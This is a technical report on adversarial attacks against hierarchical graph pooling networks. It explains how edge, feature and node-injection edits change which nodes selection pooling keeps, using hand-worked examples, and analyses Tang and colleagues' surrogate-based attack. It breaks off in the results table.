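# Adversarial attacks on hierarchical graph pooling, and why coarsening can preserve injected errors

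## What does a hierarchical pooling network compute, and what can an attacker change?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, meaning a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. Hierarchical pooling networks are graph neural networks that shrink the graph in stages, by dropping or merging nodes, and then output a label for the whole graph. An adversarial attack on such a network is a small, deliberate change to the input that makes the label wrong. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* that attacks on models that label whole graphs have received far less attention than attacks on models that label single nodes. One reason to study hierarchical pooling networks separately is that every later layer works on the graph that the earlier stages have left.

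### Graphs and their labels

In graph classification, a network trains on many graphs with one label each and predicts the labels of new graphs. Its input for each graph is two matrices. For a graph with n nodes, the adjacency matrix A is n × n, with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers describing each node. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so a usable model has to give the same label for any numbering.

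A molecule fits this format. Atoms are nodes, bonds are edges, and each row of X encodes an atom's chemical element. NCI1, a common benchmark for predicting anticancer activity, contains 4,110 compounds. They average just under 30 atoms and a little over 32 bonds, according to *Self-Attention Graph Pooling* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2019). A computer program also yields a control-flow graph, whose nodes are blocks of instructions that run straight through and whose edges are the possible jumps between blocks. The graph's label might be "malicious" or "harmless".

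Ennadir and colleagues use both examples to show why robustness matters. An edited bond type could lead to a wrong estimate of a drug's toxicity, and a subtle change to a control-flow graph could let malicious code past a detector. The malware attack is more natural because a malware author controls the program and can add an edge by inserting a jump that never executes, without changing the program's behaviour. Editing a bond makes the graph describe a different compound, so that attack amounts to falsifying a record.

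### Message passing and readout

The basic operation of nearly all these networks is message passing: a layer in which each node updates its vector from its own vector and those of its neighbours. The best-known version is the graph-convolution layer that Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*:

H′ = σ(Â H W), where Âᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼ / √(dᵢ dⱼ)

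H holds the current node vectors, one per row; in the first layer, H is X. Ã is the adjacency matrix with 1s on its diagonal, so each node counts as its own neighbour, and dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i, including itself. W is a matrix of learned weights. The function σ acts on each entry separately; it is often the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Row i of H′ is a weighted sum of the vectors of node i and its neighbours, transformed by W and σ. After two layers, a node's vector also depends on nodes two steps away.

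Adding an edge can change this sum even at nodes the edge does not touch. Suppose four nodes form a chain, 1–2–3–4, each with a single number as its feature, 1 for node 1 and 0 for the rest, and W is 1. After one layer, node 1 holds 1/2, node 2 holds 1/√6 (about 0.41), and nodes 3 and 4 hold 0. If an attacker adds an edge between nodes 1 and 4, every node has two neighbours, all the dᵢ equal 3, and nodes 1, 2 and 4 each hold 1/3. Node 4 changes because it has a new neighbour, and node 2 changes because the weight between nodes 1 and 2 depends on how many neighbours node 1 has. The term injected error means any change in node vectors, and later in edges or groupings, that an attacker's edit causes.

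Message passing produces one vector per node, but graph classification needs one vector per graph. A readout combines the node vectors in a single step by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and an ordinary classifier turns the result into a label. A flat model consists of message-passing layers followed by one readout, without shrinking the graph in between. *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling* (Ying et al., 2018) objects that such a model goes directly from atoms to the whole molecule. Chemists also think in terms of groups of atoms that act as functional units, and a flat model has no level at which such a group has its own representation.

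### What a pooling layer does

A hierarchical pooling network replaces the graph with a smaller one between message-passing layers, usually several times. *Understanding Pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (Grattarola, Bianchi and colleagues, 2021) describes more than thirty pooling methods using the same three steps.

1. Select: determine which nodes of the smaller graph each original node contributes to, and how strongly. The result is usually an assignment matrix S, with one row per original node and one column per new node. An original node may contribute to one new node, to several, or to none.
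2. Reduce: compute the vectors of the new nodes from those of the original nodes that contribute to them.
3. Connect: compute the edges of the smaller graph.

The second and third steps are usually matrix products, X′ = SᵀX and A′ = SᵀAS. *Torch Geometric Pool* (Abate, Marisca and Bianchi, 2025) sets out this form and describes a software library of 20 pooling methods. The methods differ mostly in the first step.

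The readout is the extreme case of this scheme, with a single new node. Ying and colleagues end their network this way, using an assignment matrix that is one column of 1s. A flat model with a sum readout uses such a column for every input graph, but in a hierarchical network the earlier assignment matrices depend on the input, so an edit can change both the vectors that go into the smaller graph and how they are combined.

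#### Selection pooling

Methods in this family give every node a number called the pooling score, keep the k nodes with the highest scores and drop the rest. Gao and Ji (2019), in *Graph U-Nets*, introduced a version called gPool, also known as TopKPool, which computes the score from the node's own vector. SAGPool, by Lee and colleagues, uses a graph convolution, so the node's neighbours and edges also affect the score directly. Both methods keep only the edges that already joined two kept nodes, which can leave the smaller graph badly connected. Keeping nodes 2 and 3 of the chain above leaves one edge, but keeping nodes 1 and 4 leaves none, so later message passing has no path between them. To address this, Gao and Ji added links between nodes up to two steps apart before dropping any nodes. HGP-SL, from *Hierarchical Graph Pooling with Structure Learning* (2019), uses a learned rule to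 compute a refined set of edges for the nodes it keeps.

Keeping only k nodes makes the scoring rule hard to train, because the list of kept nodes does not change smoothly with the weights behind the scores. Gao and Ji address this with a gate that squashes each kept node's score to a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the node's vector by it, so that training can adjust the scoring rule. SAGPool also multiplies by the score. An edit can therefore do damage even when the same nodes are kept, because it can change how strongly each one counts.

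#### Cluster pooling

The other family merges groups of nodes into supernodes. In DiffPool, the method of Ying and colleagues, one graph network computes new node vectors and a second computes the assignment matrix. Each row of that matrix contains a node's shares in the supernodes, which add up to 1. MinCutPool, from *Spectral Clustering with Graph Neural Networks for Graph Pooling* (2019), computes the shares by applying a small neural network to each node's vector, and adds a term to the training objective that favours groups with few edges between them. Neither method drops any node entirely. If nodes 1 and 2 of the chain are merged into one supernode and nodes 3 and 4 into another, an edge of weight 1 joins the two supernodes. The edge inside each pair becomes a loop of weight 2 from the supernode to itself, because A lists every edge twice.

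ASAP merges neighbourhoods, as cluster pooling does, and then selects among the merged clusters by score, as node dropping does. According to *ASAP* (2019), the method learns a sparse assignment of nodes to clusters and also estimates how important each node is. *A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as node dropping, probably because of this selection step. This report groups it with cluster pooling because the vectors it passes on are mixtures of several nodes, but its ranking step is open to the same kind of interference as TopKPool's.

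#### Stacking the layers

A complete network alternates graph convolutions with pooling layers. The architecture that Lee and colleagues used for their comparisons has three blocks, each a convolution followed by a pooling layer. A readout after each block concatenates the mean and the maximum of the node vectors, and the network passes the sum of the three readouts to a classifier. If each pooling layer keeps half the nodes, rounding up, a molecule of 30 atoms shrinks to 15 nodes, then 8, then 4. Because the first readout comes after the first pooling layer, an atom that this layer drops is missing from all three readouts. The network retains only the information about that atom that its neighbours took up in the first convolution.

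Shrinking a graph in stages does not always improve accuracy. Ying and colleagues reported an average gain of 5–10% over earlier pooling approaches on their benchmarks. Lee and colleagues tested SAGPool both in the three-block network and in a network that pools only once, just before the readout. On D&D, a set of protein graphs, the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 76.5% and 76.2%. On NCI1, the network with a single pooling step was clearly better, at 74.2% against 67.5%. Abate and colleagues compared many methods using one code base and found that none was best across tasks. These results are all for unaltered graphs.

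### Coarsening before training

Coarsening, which makes a smaller graph by merging nodes, is older than learned pooling layers. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) describes earlier networks that took their groupings from standard clustering algorithms such as Graclus, which merges nodes two at a time. The groupings could be computed in advance, independently of the graph convolutions. The library of Abate and colleagues can still compute and store smaller versions of every graph before training starts, but only for methods that group nodes by a fixed rule based solely on graph structure. An attacker who changes only node features therefore cannot alter such a grouping, but can alter the groupings in DiffPool or MinCutPool.

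Coarsening is also used outside graph classification, to shrink one large graph so that training a model on it takes less computation. The task is then normally node classification. A typical example from Kipf and Welling's experiments uses Cora, a citation network of 2,708 documents and 5,429 links. The model is trained on the topics of 20 documents per class and predicts the topics of others. With coarsening as preprocessing, one merges the documents into supernodes, trains the model on the smaller graph and applies it to the original nodes.

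Attack experiments in this setting provide evidence about merging, but that evidence does not automatically apply to pooling layers. The grouping comes from a separate algorithm, so the attacker has no learned scoring or assignment rule to exploit. The graph under attack is often the one the model trains on, so an edit can distort the weights as well as the prediction. The damage appears as mislabelled nodes within one graph, whereas a pooling network gives the whole graph a single label. Ying and colleagues made the same distinction when they designed DiffPool, because their layer needed a general method for pooling many different graphs, which clustering the nodes of one graph does not require. Applying a finding about coarsened citation networks to DiffPool therefore requires an argument that the merging itself produced it. Where neither kind of experiment exists, we have to rely on calculations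 on small examples like the chain, which can show that an effect is possible but not how often it occurs.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker can edit a graph in three ways. An edge edit adds or removes an edge, which changes entries of A. A feature edit changes entries of X. Node injection adds new nodes with features and edges the attacker chooses, so both matrices gain rows. For the malware author, these edits correspond to inserting a dummy jump, altering instructions inside a block, and adding a block of code that never runs. In selection pooling, injected nodes are also ranked, and any that score highly take places that original nodes would have had.

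The budget limits how much of the graph the attacker may change. Without one the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could swap the graph for another of a different class. Many budgets cap the number of edits or the percentage of edges changed. Ennadir and colleagues use a distance instead. They match the nodes of the two graphs as closely as possible, then require the size of the change in A plus the size of the change in X to stay below a number ε. Percentage budgets need care when one compares experiments, because 3% of the edges is about one edge in the average NCI1 compound but some 160 edges in Cora. Random noise is a weaker test than an attack, because an attacker looks for the most damaging graph within the budget. Ennadir and colleagues define robustness as an average over the graphs within the budget, so a model can do well by their measure and still fail badly on a few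 of those graphs.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) formulates this as two nested problems. Training finds the weights that minimise the classification loss on clean graphs. With those weights fixed, the attacker then searches the permitted graphs for one that maximises an attack loss. A poisoning attack changes the training data, so it affects the weights the model learns. In a hierarchical network, those include the weights that score or group nodes, so a poisoned model may pool even clean graphs wrongly.

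Neither formulation specifies how much the attacker knows. An attacker with full access to a model can compute how its output responds to each possible edit. One without it can train a surrogate model, design the changes on that, and then try them on the real target. Tang and colleagues do this with a surrogate made of one convolution layer, one pooling layer and a small classifier, and they only add and delete edges. Transfer is the success of changes designed on one model against another. High transfer between two networks suggests that they share a weakness, though the weakness need not be in the pooling layer, since both networks also contain message passing.

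### The expectation from image networks

Pooling came to graphs from image recognition, where people commonly credit it with making models less sensitive to small changes in the input. Max pooling shows why. It divides an image into small windows and keeps the largest value in each, so a window with the values 9, 2, 1 and 4 gives 9, even if the 2 rises to 7. Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for graphs in the introduction to their benchmark, listing reduced noise and better robustness among the benefits of pooling.

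The positions of an image's pooling windows, however, don't depend on the pixel values. Ying and colleagues observed that graphs have no natural "patch" to pool over. The pooling layer therefore has to compute its groups or ranking from data that an attacker can edit. *Domain independent post-processing with graph U-nets* (2023) also notes that max pooling compares values within one window, while gPool compares scores across the entire graph. A slightly higher score for one node can therefore displace another from the pooled graph, even if the two are far apart in the original graph.

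## How can one changed edge make a pooling layer keep the wrong nodes?

Selection pooling keeps the k nodes with the highest pooling scores, so an edit changes which nodes remain only if it moves a kept node's score below a dropped node's. How easily this happens depends on what the score is computed from and how close the scores are near the cutoff.

### Three scoring rules

In TopKPool, Gao and Ji compute the score of node i from its current vector hᵢ and a learned vector p of the same length:

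sᵢ = hᵢ · p / ‖p‖

This is the length of hᵢ along the direction of p. The formula includes no other node and no edge, which Lee and colleagues criticised. A change to hᵢ changes only sᵢ, and by no more than the length of the change to hᵢ. Edges still affect the score because Gao and Ji put a graph convolution before every pooling layer. The convolution mixes the neighbours' vectors into hᵢ, so a new edge alters that mixture before the pooling layer computes its scores.

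SAGPool brings the edges into the score itself:

s = σ(Â H θ)

Â is the normalised adjacency matrix from the graph convolution, θ is a column of learned weights, and σ is a function such as tanh, which compresses the scores without changing their order. Editing one node's features changes its score and its neighbours' scores. Adding an edge changes the scores of both endpoints and, because Â divides by neighbour counts, the scores of their other neighbours. Lee and colleagues also tried variants that add links between nodes two steps apart or stack a second convolution. Either change lets an edit affect scores one step further away.

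HGP-SL, from *Hierarchical Graph Pooling with Structure Learning*, compares each node with what its neighbours would predict:

sᵢ = ‖hᵢ − mean of hⱼ over the neighbours j of i‖₁

The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. The layer treats a node as redundant if its neighbours can reproduce its vector, so it keeps the nodes with the largest distances. Adding an edge changes the scores of its two endpoints, while editing a node's features changes the scores of that node and its neighbours. The formula contains no learned weights, so anyone who has the node vectors can compute the ranking. An attacker who makes a node's features unusual will tend to raise its score, because nodes that differ more from their neighbours score higher.

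When HGP-SL refines the edges among the kept nodes, it computes a similarity for each pair from the two nodes' vectors and adds a bonus if an edge already joined them. A wrongly kept node can therefore gain edges that were not in the original graph.

### The selection margin

Let a be the lowest score among the kept nodes and b the highest score among the dropped nodes. The selection margin is the gap between them, Δ = a − b. If every score moves by less than Δ/2, the kept set cannot change. Every kept node starts at least Δ/2 above the midpoint between a and b, and every dropped node starts at least Δ/2 below it, so no node can cross the midpoint.

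The argument doesn't depend on graphs, so the same result applies wherever software picks the k highest-scoring items. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) proves it for choosing training examples for language models. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) adds that the limit is tight if scores can move freely. When every score may shift by up to ε and the margin is below 2ε, lowering the last kept item and raising the first dropped one swaps them. An attacker on a graph has less freedom, because one edge moves several scores at once by amounts that the graph and the weights fix, so the guarantee may be pessimistic. TopKPool also keeps the same nodes if every node's vector moves by a distance of less than Δ/2.

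*Hidden Cartographer* gives a second bound, which limits the total score lost when the wrong items are chosen. If scores move by at most η, the newly chosen set's total under the original scores is at most 2η per swapped item below the best possible total. Small score changes can therefore swap only nodes that the layer already rated almost equally. If such a swap does serious harm, the two nodes must play different roles in the graph despite their similar scores.

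### A six-node example

Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 form a chain attached to node 3, so the edges are 1–2, 2–3, 1–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6. Each node has one feature, which is 0.9 for nodes 1, 2 and 3, 0 for node 4, and 0.6 for nodes 5 and 6. The first layer replaces each node's feature with the mean over the node and its neighbours. *Towards Sparse Hierarchical Graph Classifiers* (Cangea, Veličković and colleagues, 2018) uses a convolution that contains a mean of this kind, with learned weights. The pooling layer then keeps the three nodes with the highest means, which is TopKPool with one-number vectors and p = 1. The results below are hand calculations, not measurements on a trained network.

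The scores of nodes 1 to 6 are 0.9, 0.9, 0.675, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, so the layer keeps the triangle formed by nodes 1, 2 and 3. The margin between the lowest kept score and the highest dropped score is 0.675 − 0.6 = 0.075, so an edit can change the kept set only if it moves some score by at least 0.0375.

Suppose the attacker adds an edge between nodes 3 and 6. Node 3 now averages over five nodes instead of four, and its score falls to 3.3/5 = 0.66. Node 6 gains a neighbour with a high feature, and its score rises to 2.1/3 = 0.7. No other score changes. The layer now keeps nodes 1, 2 and 6 instead of the triangle formed by nodes 1, 2 and 3, so the pooled graph has one edge instead of three. Dropping node 3 also removes the attacker's edge, so someone inspecting the pooled graph would not see it.

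A feature edit can have the same effect. Raising node 6's feature from 0.6 to anything above 0.75 lifts its score past 0.675. But without the averaging layer, TopKPool would rank the raw features, the margin would be 0.3, and no edge edit could change the kept set.

To measure the swap's effect on later layers, suppose a second layer gives each node the sum of its own score and its neighbours' scores, and the results are then totalled. This example leaves out the gate, which is covered below. On the clean pooled graph, each corner of the triangle gets 2.475, for a total of 7.425. After the attack, nodes 1 and 2 get 1.8 each and node 6, which has no neighbours left, keeps its 0.7, so the total falls 42% to 4.3. In a flat model that applies the same two layers to all six nodes, the total rises 12.5%, from 12.0 to 13.5.

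Nearly all of the 42% comes from the missing edges. Before the second layer, the three pooled scores add up to 2.475 on the clean graph and 2.5 on the attacked one, so a readout at that point would barely change. Gao and Ji's extra links between nodes up to two steps apart would also hide most of the difference. Node 6 is two steps from nodes 1 and 2, through node 3 and the attacker's edge, so all three kept nodes would be neighbours. The total after the second layer would then be 7.5, only 1% above the clean value. The pooled graph would still contain the wrong node, however, and with longer vectors a classifier could well tell node 6 from node 3.

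The comparison with the flat model also depends on the readout. If both models take the maximum instead of the total, the flat result rises from 2.975 to 3.66 (23%) and the pooled result falls from 2.475 to 1.8 (27%), so the changed edge affects both models about equally.

### The jump at a tie

If node 6's score rose smoothly from 0.6 while every other score stayed fixed, the pooled total would stay at 7.425 until the score reached 0.675, because the layer drops node 6 below that threshold. Just past 0.675, node 6 would replace node 3, and the total would drop at once to 4.275, however small the last increase in the score.

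Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*. A method can produce very stable scores and still make an unstable selection, because picking the top k is discontinuous. In their simplest example, removing one voter reverses a 51% to 49% result, so a small change in the shares changes the winner. They propose returning more than k items when the scores are too close to separate. For flat models that apply a sum, mean or maximum readout after graph convolutions, Ennadir and colleagues could bound the average damage from feature edits by a constant times the budget, but no bound proportional to the budget can hold where a small change in scores makes the selection jump.

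Narrow margins between the scores of kept and dropped nodes may be common. Liang and colleagues note that many of the top-rated films in the Netflix data have almost identical average ratings. For graphs, *BN-Pool* (2025) observes that score-based pooling tends to keep neighbouring nodes with similar features and to leave whole parts of the graph under-represented. If similar neighbours also get similar scores, the cutoff will often fall between nodes with nearly equal scores, although this is an inference rather than a measurement.

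Exact ties occur. In a ring of six carbon atoms with identical features and no other atoms attached, every node has the same surroundings, so all three scoring rules give all six nodes the same score and the margin is zero. If the layer keeps half of them, the choice depends on how the software breaks ties, perhaps by node number. Keeping three consecutive atoms preserves two edges, while keeping three alternate atoms preserves none. Renumbering the atoms could then change the pooled graph without using any of the budget under Ennadir and colleagues' distance, which matches the two graphs' nodes before comparing them.

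The jump also hinders an attacker who relies on gradients, the rates at which the output responds to small changes in the input. Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k* that the list of ones and zeros marking the selected items has a derivative of zero, because a small change doesn't alter the list unless it causes a swap. The gradient of the classification loss therefore doesn't show that node 6 is about to overtake node 3. Tang and colleagues instead attack the scores, trying to push those of kept nodes below those of dropped ones.

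#### Why the gate does not remove the jump

Gao and Ji use the sigmoid function to turn a kept node's score into its gate value, while Cangea and colleagues use tanh. Cangea and colleagues point out that a kept node with a lower score retains less of its vector. This might reduce the effect of a swap, because the nodes at the cut are the lowest-scoring ones in the pooled graph.

At a tie, however, the entering and leaving nodes have the same score and therefore the same gate value. In the example, the sigmoid of 0.675 is about 0.66, so the gate scales both node 6, which enters, and node 3, which leaves, to about two-thirds of their strength. With the sigmoid gate on, adding edge 3–6 lowers the pooled total from 5.18 to 3.03, again a fall of 42%.

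The gate would smooth out the jump only if its value at the cut were close to zero. For a score of zero, tanh gives zero, whereas the sigmoid gives 0.5. A network with a tanh gate would therefore be much less sensitive to swaps if its cut fell near a score of zero, but the scoring rule doesn't ensure that it does.

### Injected nodes change k

So far k has been fixed at three. *Enhancing Graph U-Nets for Mesh-Agnostic Spatio-Temporal Flow Prediction* (2024) explains that the designer can set k as a whole number or as a share of the nodes. SAGPool, HGP-SL and the network of Cangea and colleagues all use a share r and keep rN of the N nodes, rounded up. A share suits datasets whose graphs differ in size, but it lets an attacker who can inject nodes change how many nodes the layer keeps.

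Suppose r is one half and the attacker attaches a seventh node, with feature 0, to node 4 of the clean example. The new node scores 0 and the layer drops it. But half of seven, rounded up, is four, so the layer now keeps node 6 as well. The pooled total rises from 7.425 to 8.025, or 8%, although the attacker has not changed the score of any node the layer keeps. The flat model's total stays at 12.0, because the new node contributes nothing and its only neighbour, node 4, also has a feature of 0. Similarly, the malware author of the previous section could add a block of dead code with unremarkable features and cause the network to keep a real block it would otherwise have discarded.

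High-scoring injected nodes have the opposite effect. If the attacker adds two nodes with feature 1, joined only to each other, each scores 1. The pooling layer now keeps four of the eight nodes. It selects the two new nodes along with nodes 1 and 2, and drops node 3.

When a layer keeps a fraction r of its nodes, injecting m nodes creates about rm new places. If the injected nodes all score low, original nodes fill those places. If they all score high, they fill the new places and displace about (1 − r)m original nodes. When r is large, high-scoring injected nodes therefore displace relatively few original nodes, but low-scoring ones let in many that the layer would otherwise have dropped. Cangea and colleagues kept 80% of nodes in their experiments, so five high-scoring injected nodes would displace only one original node, while five low-scoring ones would let in four. With a fixed k, each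 high-scoring injected node displaces one original node, and low-scoring ones open no places, although their edges can still alter other nodes' scores.

### When selection erases the error

An added edge can also leave the pooled graph unchanged. If the attacker joins nodes 4 and 6 instead of nodes 3 and 6, node 4's score rises from 0.5 to 0.525 and node 6's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The layer still drops both nodes, so the pooled graph is the same as on the clean input. The flat model has no such filter, and its total rises from 12.0 to 12.6. Node 6's score changed by more than five times half the margin without harm because it moved away from the cut, so the half-margin condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

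The erasure is complete only because the first layer spreads information one step. With a second averaging layer before pooling, part of the change in node 4 would reach node 3 and pass into the pooled graph.

Nine pairs of nodes in the example have no edge between them, so we can check every edge the attacker could add. Without pooling, each added edge raises the total by the sum of its two endpoints' features.

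| Added edge | Nodes kept | Total with pooling | Total without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 7.425 | 12.0 |
| 4–6 | 1, 2, 3 | 7.425 (no change) | 12.6 (+5%) |
| 3–5 | 1, 2, 3 | 7.38 (−0.6%) | 13.5 (+12.5%) |
| 1–5 or 2–5 | 1, 2, 3 | 7.2 (−3%) | 13.5 (+12.5%) |
| 1–4 or 2–4 | 1, 2, 3 | 6.75 (−9%) | 12.9 (+7.5%) |
| 1–6 or 2–6 | 1, 2, 6 | 5.675 (−24%) | 13.5 (+12.5%) |
| 3–6 | 1, 2, 6 | 4.3 (−42%) | 13.5 (+12.5%) |

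Selection makes the relative change smaller for four of the nine edges and larger for five. In the flat model, the largest change is 12.5%, which six different edges produce. With pooling, the changes range from zero to 42%. Random edits would often do little to such a network, but an attacker who can try every edge would pick edge 3–6.

These figures are illustrative and come from one scoring rule on a graph chosen to show both effects. SAGPool's rule, applied directly to the features with θ = 1, also keeps the triangle on the clean graph, but none of the nine edges changes that. Its normalisation gives higher scores to nodes with many neighbours, so edge 3–6 raises node 3's score (before tanh) from 0.745 to 0.800, while node 6 reaches only 0.632. HGP-SL's rule keeps nodes 3, 4 and 5, because the neighbours of nodes 1, 2 and 6 predict them perfectly. Edge 3–6 doesn't change this selection,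 but edge 4–6, which was harmless under the mean, raises node 6's score from 0 to 0.3 and leaves nodes 3, 5 and 6 tied for two places.

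## How does the published attack on pooling scores work, and what did it achieve?

In May 2020, Tang and colleagues published what they call the first adversarial attack on networks with hierarchical pooling. The attack targets the ranking step. It edits a graph to push the scores of nodes that pooling would normally keep below those it would drop, so that later layers compute from the wrong nodes.

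The attacker never sees the target network's weights but needs labelled graphs to train the surrogate. In the experiments, the surrogate and the targets were trained on the same graphs, so the results apply to an attacker who has the defender's training data.

### A surrogate with a simple score formula

To choose edits by gradient, the attacker has to know how each score responds to each edge and feature. Tang and colleagues found this awkward for pooling layers that rank nodes by a distance, as HGP-SL does, or by a projection, as TopKPool does. SAGPool computes its scores with a graph convolution, so they built the surrogate around a SAGPool-style layer:

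H = Â X W

s = Â H θ

The first line is the convolution, and the second gives the pooling scores. The surrogate keeps the highest-scoring half of the nodes, multiplies each remaining node's vector by the tanh of its score, and passes the result through two linear layers that output class probabilities.

Neither line contains a nonlinear function, so the two combine into s = Â² X w, where w = Wθ is a single column with one weight per feature. The surrogate therefore computes a weighted sum of each node's features and spreads these sums over the graph twice, so a node's score depends only on nodes up to two steps away. The surrogate is much simpler than the networks under attack, which have several convolutions with nonlinear functions between them, but this simplicity keeps the attack's gradient formulas short.

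### What the attack loss rewards

The attacker tries to maximize the attack loss, which is the kept nodes' scores on the original graph minus their scores on the edited one. Tang and colleagues chose this loss because the gradient of the classification loss would be tedious to work with, since it passes through the gate, the linear layers and the class probabilities. Their loss contains no label, so it rewards disturbing the ranking, whether or not the prediction changes.

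The loss is also an imperfect measure of disturbance. If an edit lowers every score in the graph by the same amount, the loss rises but the layer keeps the same nodes. An edit can also change which nodes are kept while barely raising the loss, which is worse for the attacker. When edge 3–6 swapped nodes 3 and 6 in the six-node example, most of the change came from node 6's score rising, but the loss counts only the 0.015 by which node 3's score fell. A loss based on the selection margin would count both changes.

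Because of the gate, lowering the kept nodes' scores can do harm even if the layer keeps the same nodes, so a successful attack with this loss does not prove that the layer kept the wrong nodes.

### The two gradients

For an edge between a kept node i and some node j, Tang and colleagues derive how fast the score of i changes with the entry Aᵢⱼ. In the notation used here, their result is

∂sᵢ/∂Aᵢⱼ = (hⱼ · θ + xⱼ · w / dᵢ) / √(dᵢ dⱼ)

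where hⱼ is node j's vector after the convolution, xⱼ is its row of features, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the neighbour counts used in Â. The two terms correspond to the two routes from j to the score of i. An edge lets hⱼ flow directly into the score, and it also lets xⱼ flow into node i's own vector one layer earlier. The gradient of the attack loss is the negative of this expression. The attack should therefore add edges to nodes for which the expression is negative and delete edges to nodes for which it is positive.

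The formula treats dᵢ and dⱼ as constants, although adding an edge raises both by one and so reduces the weight of all existing neighbours. As a result, the predicted change in score can have the wrong sign. In the six-node graph with W = θ = 1, node 1 has a surrogate score of 0.788. The formula predicts that adding edge 1–4 would raise the score at a rate of 0.153, so the attack would never add that edge. Recomputing the scores by hand shows that adding it lowers node 1's score to 0.747.

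For deletions, the formula can exaggerate the effect. It predicts that removing edge 1–3 would lower node 3's score by 0.313, but the score actually falls by 0.126, from 0.815 to 0.689. Part of the gap also arises because the formula changes only Aᵢⱼ, while an undirected edge also occupies Aⱼᵢ. In this example every feature and weight is zero or positive, so the formula is never negative and the attack would only delete edges. A trained network normally has weights of both signs, and how often the formula then picks a poor edge is an open question. On small molecules, an attacker could avoid the formula by recomputing the scores for every possible edge, since 30 atoms form only 435 pairs.

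The feature gradient is simpler. The score of node i changes with its own features as

∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ = (Â²)ᵢᵢ w

The factor (Â²)ᵢᵢ is positive and depends on the node's position in the graph. The attack therefore pushes the features of every node it edits in the same direction, −w, and only the size of the step varies. A defender who knew w could look for shifts in that direction in incoming graphs. The step also changes features by fractional amounts, which makes sense for measured quantities such as charge but not for a code that marks an atom as carbon or nitrogen.

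### The greedy loop

The algorithm visits the kept nodes in order of their scores, highest first. At each node i it does the following:

1. It computes the edge gradient of the attack loss for every node j.
2. It takes the entry with the largest absolute gradient and adds the edge if the gradient is positive or deletes it if the gradient is negative. If the edge to be added already exists, or the edge to be deleted does not, it moves to the next largest.
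3. It adds the feature gradient of the attack loss to node i's features.

The attack then moves to the next node in the ranking and stops when an edit would exceed the budget. Tang and colleagues change only edges in the main experiments and use the feature step in a separate test.

Starting at the top of the ranking is an inefficient way to change the kept set, because the top node's score must fall the furthest before the node drops out. In the six-node graph with mean scores, this wastes edits even if the attacker computes every score exactly. Nodes 1 and 2 tie for first place at 0.9, so suppose the loop starts at node 1. Adding edge 1–4 lowers node 1's score the most, to 0.675, but the layer still keeps nodes 1, 2 and 3. At node 2, the best edit is to add edge 2–4, which also leaves the kept set unchanged. At node 3, the loop removes the edge to node 1 or node 2, and node 4, whose score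 the two added edges have raised to 0.66, enters the kept set. The loop needs three edits to change the kept set, whereas edge 3–6 alone would change it.

Reversing the order would not fully solve the problem. If the loop started at node 3, the loss would still rank removing one of its edges within the triangle above removing edge 3–6, because that lowers node 3's score more. The score would fall to 0.6, which ties node 3 with node 6, whereas removing edge 3–6 would produce a clear swap.

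Targeting the top of the ranking still has advantages. The gate gives those nodes the most weight, so a fall in their scores changes the pooled vectors more than a similar fall near the cutoff. If a top-ranked node drops out, the network loses a node that originally scored highly, whereas a swap at the cutoff exchanges two nodes with nearly equal scores. Starting from the top therefore suits an attacker who wants to weaken the most influential nodes better than one who wants to swap nodes with the smallest change.

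### How much the budgets allow

Tang and colleagues allow an attack to change at most 5% of the N² entries in A, where N is the number of nodes. They also cap the edited graph's distance from the original at 0.25, using DeltaCon, which compares how strongly short paths connect each pair of nodes. The absolute changes to features can sum to at most 0.05. They state that the two edge limits keep the original and edited graphs more than 80% similar.

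The first limit is loose for sparse graphs, because N² counts all possible edges and molecules have very few of them. The adjacency matrix of a 30-node graph has 900 entries, and 5% of those is 45. Each undirected edge fills two entries, so the limit allows 22 edge changes. In Mutagenicity, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the average graph has about 31 edges. A connected molecule with 31 bonds and two rings has 30 atoms, so the attacker could change about 70% of its bonds. On D&D the limit hardly restricts the attacker. *EGC2* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a defence, also reruns this attack and reports that the average D&D protein has 284 nodes. The limit would then allow about 2,000 edge changes in a graph that has 716 edges.

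DeltaCon is even looser for small graphs. With the constant the experiments use, adding or removing one edge contributes about 0.0002 to the squared distance, so a distance of 0.25 permits roughly 312 edge changes regardless of graph size. That is more than two-thirds of the atom pairs in a 30-atom molecule and 44% of the edges in an average D&D graph.

In practice, Tang and colleagues kept the main attack well below the stated budgets by editing only 5% of the nodes. The loop changes one edge per node it visits, which amounts to one or two edges in a molecule of 30 atoms and about 14 edges (2%) in an average D&D graph. The headline results came from these small edits, which counts in the attack's favour, but the experiments did not check whether the edited molecules should have kept their labels.

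### Accuracy before and after the attack

Tang and colleagues used six data sets with two classes each, with 80% of the graphs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Besides D&D and Mutagenicity, the sets are ER_MD, DHFR and BZR, which are small collections of molecules, and AIDS, which labels compounds by antiviral activity. They edited the test graphs using the surrogate, then gave them to the target models, SAGPool and HGP-SL. For the random baseline, they attacked 5% of the nodes, chosen at random. All the figures below are direct measurements of the percentage of test graphs that a pooling network classified correctly.

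| Data set | Surrogate: clean / attacked | SAGPool: clean / random / attacked | HGP-SL: clean / random / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| D&D | 76.84 / 49.57 | 75.95 / 64.41 / 55.42 | 79.98 / 66.10 / 57.14 |
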